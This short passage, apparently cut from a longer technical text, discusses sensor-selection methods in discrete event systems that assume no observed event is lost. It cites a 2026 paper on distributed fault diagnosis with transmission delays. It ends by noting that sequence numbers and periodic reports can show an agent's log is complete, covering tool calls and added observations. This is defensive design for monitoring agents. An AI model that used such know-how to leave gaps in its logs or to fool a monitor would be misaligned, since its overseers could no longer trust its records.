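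The sensor-selection methods described here assume that every observed event reaches the observer, so an engineer has to establish the last column separately. *Distributed Fault Diagnosis in Discrete Event Systems with Transmission Delay Impairments* (2026) lists combining impaired transmission with dynamic sensor activation as future work. Sequence numbers and periodic reports can show that no entry is missing from an agent's log, but they must cover the added observations as well as the tool calls.
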